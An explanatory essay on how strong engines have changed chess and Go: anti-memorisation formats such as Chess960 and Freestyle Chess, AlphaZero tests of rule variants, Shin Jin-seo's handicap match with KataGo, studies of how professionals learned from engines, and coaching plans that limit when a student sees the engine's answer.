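Every ordinary chess game starts from the same position, so a player can reuse analysis for years. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many openings are worth considering. AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability before the program searches ahead. Over the first ten moves by each side, these probabilities were equivalent to about 2.6 trillion equally likely openings, or roughly four plausible moves at every turn. A player chooses half of the moves, so preparing for everything up to move ten would mean learning about the square root of that number, or 1.6 million lines.

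Nobody needs to learn that many, because some first moves lead to much narrower play. There are an estimated 20 billion or so openings if White begins by advancing the king's pawn two squares, but nearly 7 trillion if White begins with the king's knight. Players can narrow the choice further by studying an opponent's published games. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a "non-negligible" number of games end while both players are still following their home preparation.

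Preparation also takes judgement, because players must choose what to study and understand the position when their memorised moves run out. Before changing any rules, organisers can check how much memory matters by recording the move at which each player first thinks for more than five minutes. If the typical figure rises from move 10 to move 18 over a few seasons, players are deciding less of the game at the board.

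### Openings drawn by lot in checkers

Checkers players changed their rules long before computers, because nineteenth-century masters knew the safest openings and drew game after game with them. American championships began choosing the first two moves by lot in 1900, and the first three in 1934. Players now draw a card, called a ballot, from a deck of about 150 accepted openings. They play two games from that opening, one with each colour, so that neither player gains if it favours one side.

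The ballots forced players out of their favourite lines, but the deck is public and finite. At two hours per opening, a player could learn the whole deck in about 300 hours, and serious players did. Draws remained common among top players, as in the six games between Tinsley and Chinook in 1994. Players also lost the freedom to choose an opening that suited their style.

### Chess960

Chess960 goes further by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns. White's pieces stand in a random order on the back row, and Black's mirror them. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king must stand somewhere between the rooks, which keeps castling possible on both sides. The number of starting positions follows from placing the pieces in turn:

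1. One bishop goes on any of the four light squares and the other on any of the four dark ones: 4 × 4 = 16 ways.
2. The queen goes on any of the six remaining squares: 6 ways.
3. The two knights, which are interchangeable, go on any two of the remaining five: (5 × 4) / 2 = 10 ways.
4. The king takes the middle one of the last three squares and the rooks take the outer two: 1 way.

That makes 16 × 6 × 10 × 1 = 960 positions, including the ordinary one. Studying each for two hours would take 1,920 hours, about a full working year. Someone who plays 50 games a year would meet any given position about once in 19 years, so learning specific moves is of little use. But if the organiser announces the position the evening before, players can prepare for it overnight with an engine.

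Varying the starting position also has drawbacks. Some positions favour White more than others, and playing each one twice to correct for this doubles the length of a match. Opening books are no use, spectators can't recognise the opening, and an amateur who has played the same defence for thirty years has to give it up.

Bobby Fischer, the American world champion from 1972 to 1975, presented the rules of Chess960 in Buenos Aires in June 1996, a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He objected to memorisation in general, a problem that engines later made much worse. A festival in Mainz, Germany, ran Chess960 events through the 2000s, and FIDE held world championships in 2019, which Wesley So won, and in 2022, which Hikaru Nakamura won.

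### Freestyle Chess and the fight over a title

In 2024 Magnus Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner launched a commercial Chess960 series called Freestyle Chess. Its players compete without computer help, unlike those in the freestyle tournaments of 2005.

The founders wanted to crown a world champion. FIDE replied that only it could award a world title in any variant of chess, and recalled the harm done by an earlier split. It allowed players to enter the 2025 tour, but planned a contract clause that would bar anyone who played in other unapproved world championships from two consecutive cycles of its own. Pretot (2025), reporting for Reuters, saw messages in which FIDE's president, Arkady Dvorkovich, promised to resign if players suffered for taking part in the tour. FIDE's council then gave players until 4 February 2025, three days before the first event, to sign a waiver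 to remain eligible. Carlsen had already declared himself "at full war with FIDE", as the Chess.com reporter TarjeiJS (2026) recalls in *Freestyle Chess Partners With FIDE To Stage Official World Championship In February*.

The tour paid well. It gave $200,000 to Levon Aronian, who won its Las Vegas event that July, and $140,000 to the runner-up, Hans Niemann (Freestyle Chess, 2025). The size of its audience is harder to judge. *Chesstival and Freestyle Chess Grand Slam Reach Millions Around the World* (Ratnaparkhi, 2025) reports over 6.5 million live views and 1.5 million hours watched, or about 14 minutes per view, but these totals include a show event with basketball stars.

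By comparison, Statista's *Most popular live-streamed chess events worldwide as of April 2024* (2024) gives peak audiences of 613,000 for the 2021 classical title match and 572,000 for the 2023 match. A peak counts people watching at the same moment, while views count every time somebody opens a stream. If the Las Vegas broadcasts lasted a hypothetical 50 hours in total, their average audience was 30,000. The 6.5 million views therefore don't show that Freestyle had overtaken classical chess.

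The two sides reached a settlement on 7 January 2026. FIDE kept the sole right to approve world championships, and Freestyle Chess got an official one, to be held that February at Weissenhaus, a resort on Germany's Baltic coast (FIDE, 2026). Eight players competed over three days for $300,000, including $100,000 for the winner. Carlsen beat Fabiano Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final. Nakamura, the reigning champion from 2022, had turned down his invitation. TarjeiJS quotes him complaining that the prize fund was less than a third of the original and that the event had dropped classical-length games.

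FIDE (2026) has scheduled women's and open championships at the same resort for February 2027. The first women's championship, with a $50,000 fund, had been planned for late 2026, so it has apparently been delayed. Some players qualify in person. FIDE's *Vincent Keymer wins Freestyle Chess Open* (2026) reports that Keymer qualified by winning an open tournament in Karlsruhe, which paid him €60,000. Others qualify online. Pranav earned his place over 19 weeks of internet play, according to ChessBase's *Pranav Venkatesh and Anna Muzychuk qualify for 2027 FIDE Freestyle Chess World* (2026). With online qualifying, a fair title depends on catching people who use engines at home, because shuffling the pieces doesn't prevent this.

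### Shorter games and Carlsen's title

Shorter time limits don't change the opening, but they give players less time to think afterwards. Players then make more mistakes, so fewer games end in a draw. Even AlphaZero drew more often with one minute per move than with one second.

Memorised moves may help more in a short game, however. If a prepared opening makes the opponent think for 20 minutes, that uses a sixth of a two-hour allowance but almost half of a 45-minute one. The prepared player is also more likely to lose the advantage later in a short game. Shorter games are therefore a better remedy for draws than for memorisation.

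People often link Carlsen's decision to give up the classical title to this debate. In 2018 he and Caruana drew all twelve classical games of their title match, and Carlsen won it in rapid games. In July 2022 he said he would not defend the title again because he was not motivated to play another match. Months of opening preparation may have reduced his motivation, but he had also won five title matches and had little left to prove. He continued to play other formats. ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026) counts five classical titles, six in rapid, nine in blitz and one in Freestyle.

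FIDE is testing a format that combines several speeds. Norway Chess, a tournament organiser, created the Total Chess tour, which held a pilot in Budapest in November 2026. The tour's slowest games give each player 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and FIDE rates them as classical. From 2027 the winner will be called the FIDE World Combined Champion, according to ChessBase's *Who will become the FIDE World Combined Champion?* (2026). The top two will enter the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the classical title.

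The pilot exposed a flaw in the scoring, which could decide a match before its last game. Lichess' *Total Chess 2026* (2026) gives the running scores in the final, where Alireza Firouzja beat Anish Giri. These scores imply that a win was worth one point in each of four blitz games, four in each of two rapid games and eight in the one classical game, played last. A player more than eight points ahead after the rapid games could not be caught, but the classical game was still scheduled. Carlsen twice had such a lead over Bibisara Assaubayeva and failed to play the classical game both times.

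He later forfeited three games against Vladislav Artemiev while their match was still undecided, so the scoring doesn't explain those forfeits. FIDE referred them to its ethics commission and criticised the arbiters, according to ChessBase's *FIDE statement on the conclusion of the Total Chess World Championship Tour* (2026). FIDE also plans to revise the regulations for 2027. The simplest correction would be to cancel games that can no longer affect the result, but this would still disappoint spectators who bought a ticket to see Carlsen play a slow game.

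### Testing new rules with AlphaZero

Trying out a new rule used to take years of play by many people. Vladimir Kramnik, who wanted to abolish castling, worked with DeepMind on a faster method. Tomašev and colleagues describe how they trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each with one main rule changed. Each version then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. The program picked each side's first ten moves partly at random so that the games would vary.

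The table shows six of the variants. White's score is from the one-minute games and counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The last column gives an estimate of the number of plausible openings up to move ten.

| Rule | Draws | White's score | Plausible openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | In between | 50.8% | 2.6 trillion |
| No castling | Among the fewest | 51.3% | 1.0 trillion |
| Torpedo: pawns may always advance two squares | Among the fewest | 54.0% | 1.3 trillion |
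| Semi-torpedo: pawns may also do so from the third row | Among the fewest | 50.9% | 55 trillion |
| Stalemate counts as a win | Among the fewest | 51.1% | 4.0 trillion |
| Pawns may step back one square | Among the most | 50.1% | 107 trillion |
| Pawns advance only one square at a time | Among the most | 50.3% | 82,000 trillion |

White's score also limits the draw rate. If White scores e, its wins exceed its losses by 2e − 1 of all games, so at least that share of games had a winner. At most 92% of the Torpedo games were therefore drawn, compared with at most 98.4% in ordinary chess.

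Variants with fewer draws usually had a drawback. The four with the fewest draws also gave White the largest advantage, although organisers can offset that by having players swap colours. Chess without castling has fewer plausible openings than ordinary chess, so players might eventually find them easier to memorise. Semi-torpedo looks better on this evidence, with fewer draws and about twenty times as many openings.

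Variants that are difficult for AlphaZero may not be difficult for people, and Tomašev and colleagues say their results need testing in human play. In the first no-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner. That may be partly because the players were new to the rule, since people make more mistakes in unfamiliar positions. Anyone who can train an engine to test a new rule can also train one to prepare for it, so a variant with a single starting position offers only temporary relief from engine preparation.

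### Shin Jin-seo and the two-stone handicap

Chess960 and shorter games change contests between people, while a handicap can make a contest with a machine worth watching again. Live in the Future (2026) estimates that a two-stone handicap in Go is worth about 18 points of territory, a large lead in a game that professionals often win by one or two.

Shin Jin-seo chose a two-stone handicap for his match with KataGo in July 2026. He said that nobody could now beat an engine on even terms, that three stones would probably favour him and that two seemed worth trying. The terms appear in 인사이트's *2점 깔고 도전합니다"... 신진서 9단이 '3억+제네시스' 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play every move within 20 seconds. Shin received 50 million won for each game, another 50 million for each win, and a car worth about 100 million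 for two wins.

Shin resigned the first game. He won the second by 4.5 points in 290 moves, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). At 20 seconds a move, the engine had at most about 48 minutes of computing time in that game. Shin won the third by 11.5 points, according to 세계일보's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026).

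The result shows that the best human player can beat a top engine with two stones and far more time, but not that he could do so on even terms. If the estimate of 18 points is right, KataGo recovered most of its deficit in the second game and about a third of it in the third. A headline such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) misleads readers by leaving out the handicap.

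The match also doesn't show that people are catching up. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game has a 22% chance of winning at least two out of three, so Shin may have been the underdog even with his two stones. 정 (2026) writes in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]* that Shin had also worked on his strategy for more than a month. Korean professionals train with KataGo, so he could practise against his actual opponent. To measure progress, organisers could keep a copy of the 2026 version and have the leading player face it every year on the same terms, over perhaps 20 games.

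### How new formats fail

It is easier to add a chess format than to retire one. ChessBase's *Total Chess* (2026) cites a count of 151 official world chess championships, to which Total Chess will add another, though ChessBase warned that it might have misunderstood the new rules. Most of those titles presumably do little harm, because nobody confuses an under-12 champion with the world champion. The harm comes when two people have a claim to the same title, as happened after Garry Kasparov broke with FIDE in 1993 and chess had rival champions until 2006. Early signs of such a split are that an organiser advertises a world title before agreeing it with the federation, that a federation starts writing exclusion clauses, or that the strongest player stays away. Gukesh D and Javokhir Sindarov are playing for the classical title in Geneva until 13 December 2026, while Carlsen still heads the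 rating list.

Changing the rules can also make past games less useful to members. AlphaZero's games suggest that the Chigorin Defence, a respectable if unusual opening in ordinary chess, loses by force or nearly so if pawns can move sideways. A century of games in that opening would then teach players little. Ratings can also lose their meaning if a federation counts 45-minute games as classical. The early sign is a consistent difference between players' results in the faster and slower games. FIDE could calculate separate ratings for a year before deciding whether to merge them.

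Memorisation returns when there are few enough starting positions to study, as in checkers. Organisers can watch for it with the same record of when players first stop to think. If players stop to think later in the game each season, the new format is losing its effect. Study guides to individual starting positions are another warning sign, because they suggest that someone plans to study those positions.

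Sponsors usually give some notice as well. The 2025 Freestyle tour planned five events. A week before the first, Firstpost (2025) relayed a report that the Delhi event might move for lack of interest. TarjeiJS (2025) reported in *Freestyle Chess Calls Off India Event, Buettner Steps Down As CEO* that it was cancelled that summer because it had no sponsors. Buettner was back as chief executive by January 2026, but would not commit to a full tour that year. The remaining championship takes place at his own hotel, so it could lose its money and venue if he changes his mind. Before players give up other events for a new tour, they can ask how many of its later stops have a signed sponsor and who pays the prizes if a sponsor withdraws.

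## Training and coaching with a stronger machine

New formats make memorised openings less useful, but players still study with an engine at home. How much they learn depends largely on when they look at its answer, which a coach can influence far more easily than a federation can. Professional Go provides some of the best evidence because complete game records survive from before and after strong engines appeared.

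### A review session before and after engines

Until 2016, Go professionals learned mainly from one another. After a game, the opponents replayed it from memory, often with colleagues around the board, and argued about which move had decided it. They also met in groups to study the latest tournament games. Some students lived with a teacher, as Lee Chang-ho did as a boy. When people disagreed about a move, the strongest player's opinion usually prevailed.

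Go players now review their games with an engine, which shows each player's winning chances throughout the game and marks the moves it rates highest. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) quotes Shin Jin-seo as saying that this had made the old practice of replaying and discussing games almost meaningless. He called a drop in winning chances from 60% to 40% an error, and one from 80% to 20% a critical mistake. He spends more than ten hours a day with AI, according to Yangcheng Evening News (2026). Professionals used to rest or look through old games on the day before a match, but Lee Sedol said in a September 2026 talk, reported by Jang Min-kwon, that they now practise against engines until just before play starts.

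One advantage of the old session was that players needed a reason for a move to defend it to colleagues. Anyone can read an engine's graph without having a reason, and the engine doesn't supply one. In the forum thread *Article*, opened by Matovic (2026), readers quote much of a long MIT Technology Review article on Go training, published on 27 February 2026. One professional, Kim, told the magazine that she learns from AI less by reasoning through each move than by developing a gut feeling. Nam Chi-hyung, who teaches Go at Myongji University in South Korea, said that top players had not yet worked out the general principles behind the engine's moves.

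Coaches still have plenty to do, even though a phone can outplay them. If an engine flags twenty mistakes in a game, the coach picks the two that the student is ready to understand, or notices that five of them came from the same wrong idea. The coach can also recommend a move that the engine ranks second. Suppose the engine's top move gives a 60% chance of winning if the student finds the next four moves and 40% otherwise, and the student finds them half the time. The student's overall chance is then 50%, so a simpler move that gives them a 55% chance is better. When nobody knows why a move works, the coach should say so, because an invented explanation teaches the student a false rule.

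### How an engine scores a move

Coaches and researchers both need a number for how good a move was. The usual method compares it with the engine's favourite in the same position:

score = 100 − (W_best − W_played)

W is the percentage chance of winning that the engine calculates after each move. If the engine's top-rated move leads to 58% and the student's move leads to 53%, the student scores 95. A student who plays the top-rated move scores 100.

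Scoring players with an engine risks being circular, because players who copy that engine's habits will score well whether or not they understand the game any better. Choi and colleagues scored professionals with Leela Zero, a free Go engine that the South Korean national team used for training. The engine may also be wrong. Kellin Pelrine beat a top program with a pattern it failed to recognise, and his winning moves might have scored badly.

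The scores are still informative. The engines beat everyone under normal conditions, and in Choi and colleagues' data, players with better scores won more often. A safer design would score players with an engine they don't train with. Chess has a better check for the end of the game, since databases give the exact result of every position with seven pieces or fewer.

Measuring mistakes by lost winning chances also distorts their size. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the Go blogger tuesdaybornwhale tested this on an empty board with a home computer. White receives points as compensation for moving second. Cutting these from 7.5 to 6.5 lowered White's winning chances from 60% to 44%, a drop of 16 percentage points for a single point. Late in a lopsided game, a one-point mistake may barely change the percentage, and a player whose chances are already down to 10% cannot lose another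 15 percentage points. Coaches can avoid the problem by using KataGo's estimate of the final margin to count how many points of territory each move lost.

### What professionals gained

The largest study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), covers more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo to simulate 10,000 continuations for each move, and scored the move by the formula above. Average move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

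Move quality rose by about 0.6 percentage points a move for familiar moves and 1.1 for novel ones. A move counted as novel if the sequence from the start of the game through that move had not appeared in the records before. Novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones before AI, but only 0.1 worse afterwards. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI may have led people to explore new moves, which improved their play.

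A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 percentage points over the 30 moves a player makes in the first 60, or roughly one point of territory at the blogger's conversion rate. The conversion is rough because winning chances don't simply add up. Professionals often win by one or two points, so the gain would matter against an opponent who had not improved. Since most opponents improved too, few players will have noticed it in their results.

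Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period in more detail, using 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019. They compared play before and after February 2017, when the first public engine stronger than the best professionals came out. Over the first 30 moves, the average gap between players' moves and the engine's top-rated move fell from 2.47 percentage points to about 1.71, a reduction of 30.5%. Players made between 0.15 and 0.5 fewer serious errors per game, and their worst mistake was 4 to 7 points smaller.

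Professionals might have been improving for other reasons, so Choi and colleagues also compared countries. Interest in AlphaGo was much lower in Japan than in China or South Korea. Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players, which suggests that engines caused at least part of the gain.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) argues that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions. The study analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players from 2014 to 2020. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, players could see only the moves it had chosen. From October 2017, free engines also showed them the AI's estimated chances of winning and how it would have answered other moves. Players improved only after this second change. However, the free engines also let players analyse their own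 games as often as they liked, and the data cannot separate the effect of this extra practice from the effect of seeing the AI's reasoning.

Home chess computers helped players improve even though they were much weaker than today's engines. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) estimated this effect by comparing players who got access to the computers earlier with those who got it later. The computers helped mainly by replacing human training partners, who were hard to find. But players who trained this way did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, so they still needed practice against people.

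### The dispute over move 60

A professional Go game lasts more than 200 moves, but Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 because earlier work had found learning concentrated there. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale considers this the most important fact about the study, because the first 60 moves rarely decide a game. Players fill much of the opening with joseki, standard corner sequences they know by heart. The blogger estimates making only five to ten real decisions in that stage, and concludes that professionals have memorised the sequences the engine recommends without improving in the parts of the game that matter most.

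Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation alone explained the players' improvement. They argued that, if it did, players would not have improved on moves that differed from the engine's first choice, on moves after the twentieth, or in reply to an opponent who had left the engine's line. Players improved in all three cases, although the reported gains stop at move 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, which seemed to rule out memorisation.

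The blogger answers that Go players memorise corners rather than whole boards. By move 7, one of the blogger's own games no longer matched any game in a database of 80,000, yet up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Opening positions also often have more than ten moves that are nearly as good as the favourite, and strong players know many of them. A player can therefore depart from the engine's first choice and still be relying on memory. This reply is convincing, so the tests don't rule out memorisation.

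Later play may have changed too. Choi and colleagues suggest that the engine's influence would be easiest to detect early, because someone who plays 100 practice games against an engine sees similar openings 100 times but may meet any given middlegame position only once. In their data, young professionals improved by 0.209 points more than older ones when averaged over moves 1–30, but by only 0.053 when averaged over moves 1–180. This implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points on moves 31–180, roughly a tenth of the early figure. The scoring may also understate later improvement, because saving a point in a lopsided game barely changes the chances of winning.

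Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600, without scoring their quality. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, then went back to changing at its usual pace. The same happened with moves three to five. The engines therefore did not revolutionize how players begin the game.

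Play across the whole board has shifted over a longer period. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the unsettled parts of a position depend on one another. The researchers treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network. They used KataGo to estimate how an extra stone would change who ends up owning each, and linked parts more strongly when their ownership changed together. Their measure, tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. It equals w for two areas joined by a link of strength w and 2w for three areas all joined by links of that strength, so several entangled fights produce more tension than separate ones.

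Tension over the first 200 moves in Go games rose between 1980 and 2026, and was consistently higher after 2016 than before. Amateurs' tension falls as they get stronger, so general improvement cannot explain the rise. The rise began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them, so engines probably didn't start it. Tension peaked in 2016–2019, which fits a later influence from AlphaGo and its successors.

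In balanced games, players' error rate still climbs through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, so more tension doesn't mean better moves. But if professionals now face harder middlegames, an unchanged error rate would be a sign of improvement. A study could test whether they have improved by comparing points lost after move 60 in equally tense positions from before and after 2017.

| Study | Moves covered | What it can show |
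|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 1–60 | Quality and novelty in the opening |
| Choi and colleagues | Mainly 1–30, with a check up to 180 | Quality, and how the gain fades |
| Shin, Kim and Kim | Whole games | When Korean professionals improved |
| Beheim | 1–2, with a check of 3–5 | Popularity of openings |
| Cerioli and colleagues | 1–200 | Entanglement of the position |

### Have styles converged?

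Professional Go openings have become more alike, according to *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, AI Productivity's summary of the MIT Technology Review article. It says players now train by copying the engine's moves as closely as they can instead of developing their own strategic philosophy. Lee told the magazine that Go had become "a mind sport".

Beheim's figures complicate this account, because the diversity of openings reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and rose moderately when strong engines arrived. Players had converged, at least on the first two moves, without help from AI. Beheim measures diversity as an effective number of openings, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of games that begin with each opening. Four equally popular openings give 4, but if one accounts for 97% of games and the others for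 1% each, the number falls to about 1.2.

Players may still have converged on longer sequences. If everyone adopts the same new corner sequence from an engine, it counts as novel when it first appears but makes games more alike later. This would explain why Shin and colleagues found novelty while professionals describe sameness. Cerioli and colleagues also cite earlier research that found convergence on fewer patterns.

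Players still have room to differ from one another. Shin Jin-seo's moves match the engine's top choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to Yangcheng Evening News. So even the professional best known for playing like AI plays a different move most of the time. His match against KataGo also suggests that imitation has limits. In the first game, the engine's third move surprised him so much that he considered his preparation useless. *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026) reports that he said afterwards that copying the AI had drawn him into fights he lost, and that building the position in his own style worked better. However, he had two handicap stones, and quiet play suits someone who starts ahead.

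A club can test whether its players' styles have become more alike by removing the names from 40 recent games and asking experienced members who played each one. It can then repeat the test with games from 2010. If members do much worse with the recent games, players have probably become harder to tell apart.

### Who gained

Engines help most when good human partners are hard to reach. MIT Technology Review reports that engines have greatly improved training for women who play Go, who had long been at a disadvantage. Checking men's games with an engine also made some of the men seem less formidable. "Now, I know that they make mistakes," one player told the magazine. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international Go tournament, though one player's success can't show how much engines contributed.

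In the forum thread, a reader objected that engines haven't narrowed the gap between men and women in chess in the same way. Another suggested that women had found it harder to get top-level training in Go, partly because students traditionally lived in a master's house. If so, engines helped mainly by giving players access to that level of training. They should then help a talented child in a small town more than one who already trains with professionals every day, especially as Go schools close.

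Chess players have been earning the grandmaster title at younger ages. Bobby Fischer earned it at 15 in 1958, Sergey Karjakin at 12 in 2002 and Abhimanyu Mishra at 12 in 2021. India had no grandmaster until 1988 and now has more than 80. Engines and databases probably contributed to both changes, but so did money, coaching and more tournaments in which players can earn the title. Most of the fall in age had happened by 2002, when computers were only about as strong as the best human players.

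Choi and colleagues found that Go professionals under 28 also improved more than older ones, and that the younger players' chance of winning rose by about three percentage points. The study doesn't show whether older players practised less with engines or got less from each hour, so it doesn't give their coaches grounds to assume that they can't learn from engines.

Sources still disagree about whether the gap between strong and weak professionals has narrowed. MIT Technology Review says it has, because everyone can now perfect their openings. Lee said the opposite in the lecture Jo covered. In September 2026 he added that a player who understood three of every ten AI moves could rank among the best.

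The averages above don't show whether the gap between stronger and weaker professionals has grown. The essayist Karlsson once took the graph by Shin and colleagues to mean that today's weakest professionals are better than the strongest before AI. He corrected this after a reader pointed out that the band around the line shows uncertainty about the average, not the range of skill among players. Researchers could measure the gap by calculating each professional's average loss in points for every year and comparing the spread over time.

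### Recognising a good move and finding one

Students often overestimate what they have learned because an engine's move looks obvious once it is on the board. Accepting a move the engine has shown takes much less skill than finding it. During a game, the student has to notice that something needs attention, think of the move among perhaps 200 legal ones, and work out the opponent's best reply.

A coach can measure the difference between recognizing a good move and finding one. Suppose a student sees the engine's move beside a plausible mistake and picks the right one in 80% of positions. About half of the student's guesses will be right, so the student knew about 60% of the answers (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). If the same student finds only 25% of similar moves when no options are shown, more time with the engine's answers may not help, and the student needs practice at finding moves.

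People can learn to apply chess concepts discovered by a machine. DeepMind researchers searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people did not already use, turned them into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles built around the same concepts. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone. The method is still a useful model for coaches because it tested whether the grandmasters could find moves in positions they had not seen.

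### Before, during or after one's own attempt

Experiments with language models give the best evidence on when students should see an answer. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, gave 1,200 people practice problems and varied whether they saw the answer before or after trying. The model's explanations raised scores on a later test in both cases, but more for people who had tried first. Seeing the answer first therefore still helps, and it suits beginners who could not make a sensible attempt.

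Help during the attempt is riskier. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than classmates without AI, but 17% worse on an exam that everyone took without it. Other students used a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answer. They did 127% better in practice and about as well as the students without AI in the exam, so the hints avoided the harm but produced no lasting gain.

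Adults learning a new skill have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

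Help from a good tutor can be worthwhile while a learner is still working on a problem. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as in an active-learning class. The tutor guided them one step at a time, whereas a Go engine in its normal mode immediately shows the best move.

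How much learners improve also depends on who decides when they get help. In a chess training experiment lasting several months, Poulidis and colleagues (2025, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*) found that learners who could ask for AI help whenever they wanted improved only about half as much as those whose program rationed it. Coaches should therefore set the timing themselves, at least at first, instead of relying on the student's willpower.

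None of these experiments tested professional players, and most measured learning over days or weeks. Still, their results are consistent enough to support a default for anyone past the beginner stage of trying a problem and committing to an answer before looking at the machine's.

### A practice plan

The plan below is for a Go player with about five hours a week and a coach for part of one evening. Chess players can use it with small changes.

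| Day | Task | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 2 hours | Play one slow game against a person | Closed |
| Saturday, 30 minutes | Replay it with the opponent and write down the three hardest decisions, with reasons | Closed |
| Sunday, 45 minutes | Look for a better move in each of the three positions and write down the expected reply | Closed |
| Sunday, 30 minutes | Compare the answers with the engine's and count the points lost | Open |
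| Wednesday, 45 minutes | Explain one of the engine's moves to the coach, who then changes the position | Coach only |
| Friday, 30 minutes | Solve ten positions from two to four weeks earlier, with the board rotated | Closed until the end |

Suppose the student defended a corner at move 74, and KataGo estimates that this lost six points compared with a move on the far side. The student explains that the corner was already safe. On Wednesday the coach adds an enemy stone that puts the corner in danger. If the student still plays on the far side, they have remembered the move without understanding the reason for it. The student should also play the original defensive move against the engine to see how it punishes the mistake, because a human opponent may not.

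Rotating the board on Friday prevents the student from relying on a picture of the position. To see whether the plan works, the coach can test the student on 60 new positions at the start and 60 others of equal difficulty three months later. A rise from 40% to 60% correct would be just over two standard errors, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. With only 20 positions in each test, the same rise could easily be chance.

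### Signs of dependence

The clearest warning that a student is relying on the engine is that their scores rise in sessions with the engine open but stay flat on the Friday positions. The coach can also compare the points a student loses in the last five moves of a memorised sequence with those lost in the five moves after it. Some increase is normal, but a sudden jump suggests that the student learned the sequence without understanding the position it leads to.

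Other signs appear in how the student studies. The student might open the engine sooner each week, which the coach can check by asking them to note the time. They might be able to name the best move but not the opponent's best reply, or they might not say who is ahead until they see the engine's estimate. The student may not notice any of this. Even tuesdaybornwhale, an experienced competitor, describes fighting the temptation to stop thinking whenever the engine is on.

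Experts may also lose skill when they work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But these doctors had learned their skill long before AI was introduced, so coaches should keep testing even strong players without the engine.

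A student who shows several of these signs can keep using the engine, but for a month the coach can open it only after the student has sent in written answers, and then repeat the unaided test. If the score recovers, the student can gradually go back to deciding when to use the engine. If it doesn't, the positions may be too hard, and the coach should try easier ones before concluding that the engine is the cause.

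## Keeping an audience and an income

Professionals who train with an engine all day need someone to pay for it. Their money comes from spectators, sponsors, pupils and sometimes governments, who could all watch or consult a stronger machine for free. Machines have surpassed people in chess, shogi and Go, but the three games have fared differently. Chess has gained a huge online audience. Shogi has a national star, but its number of players is slowly falling. Go has lost half its players in Japan since 2006, and South Korea's only university Go department no longer admits students.

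### How chess grew

The chess boom began in 2020, 23 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026). Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*, which ranked first in 63 countries after its release in October 2020.

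Registered accounts overstate the number of players, because people open several and rarely close them. Counting each game once for each of its two players, the total number of games averages about 20 per account for the quarter. Keen players play hundreds, so a large share of the accounts must be idle. Tournament entries are a stricter measure. FIDE has put more than a decade of participation and tournament data online, as ChessBase's *Chess by the Numbers* (2026) describes. A national federation can use this data to check how many online players have played in person.

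Beginners used to need a club to find an opponent of their own strength. On the platforms, someone who had just finished *The Queen's Gambit* could start a game against an equally weak stranger within a minute and see an engine's analysis afterwards.

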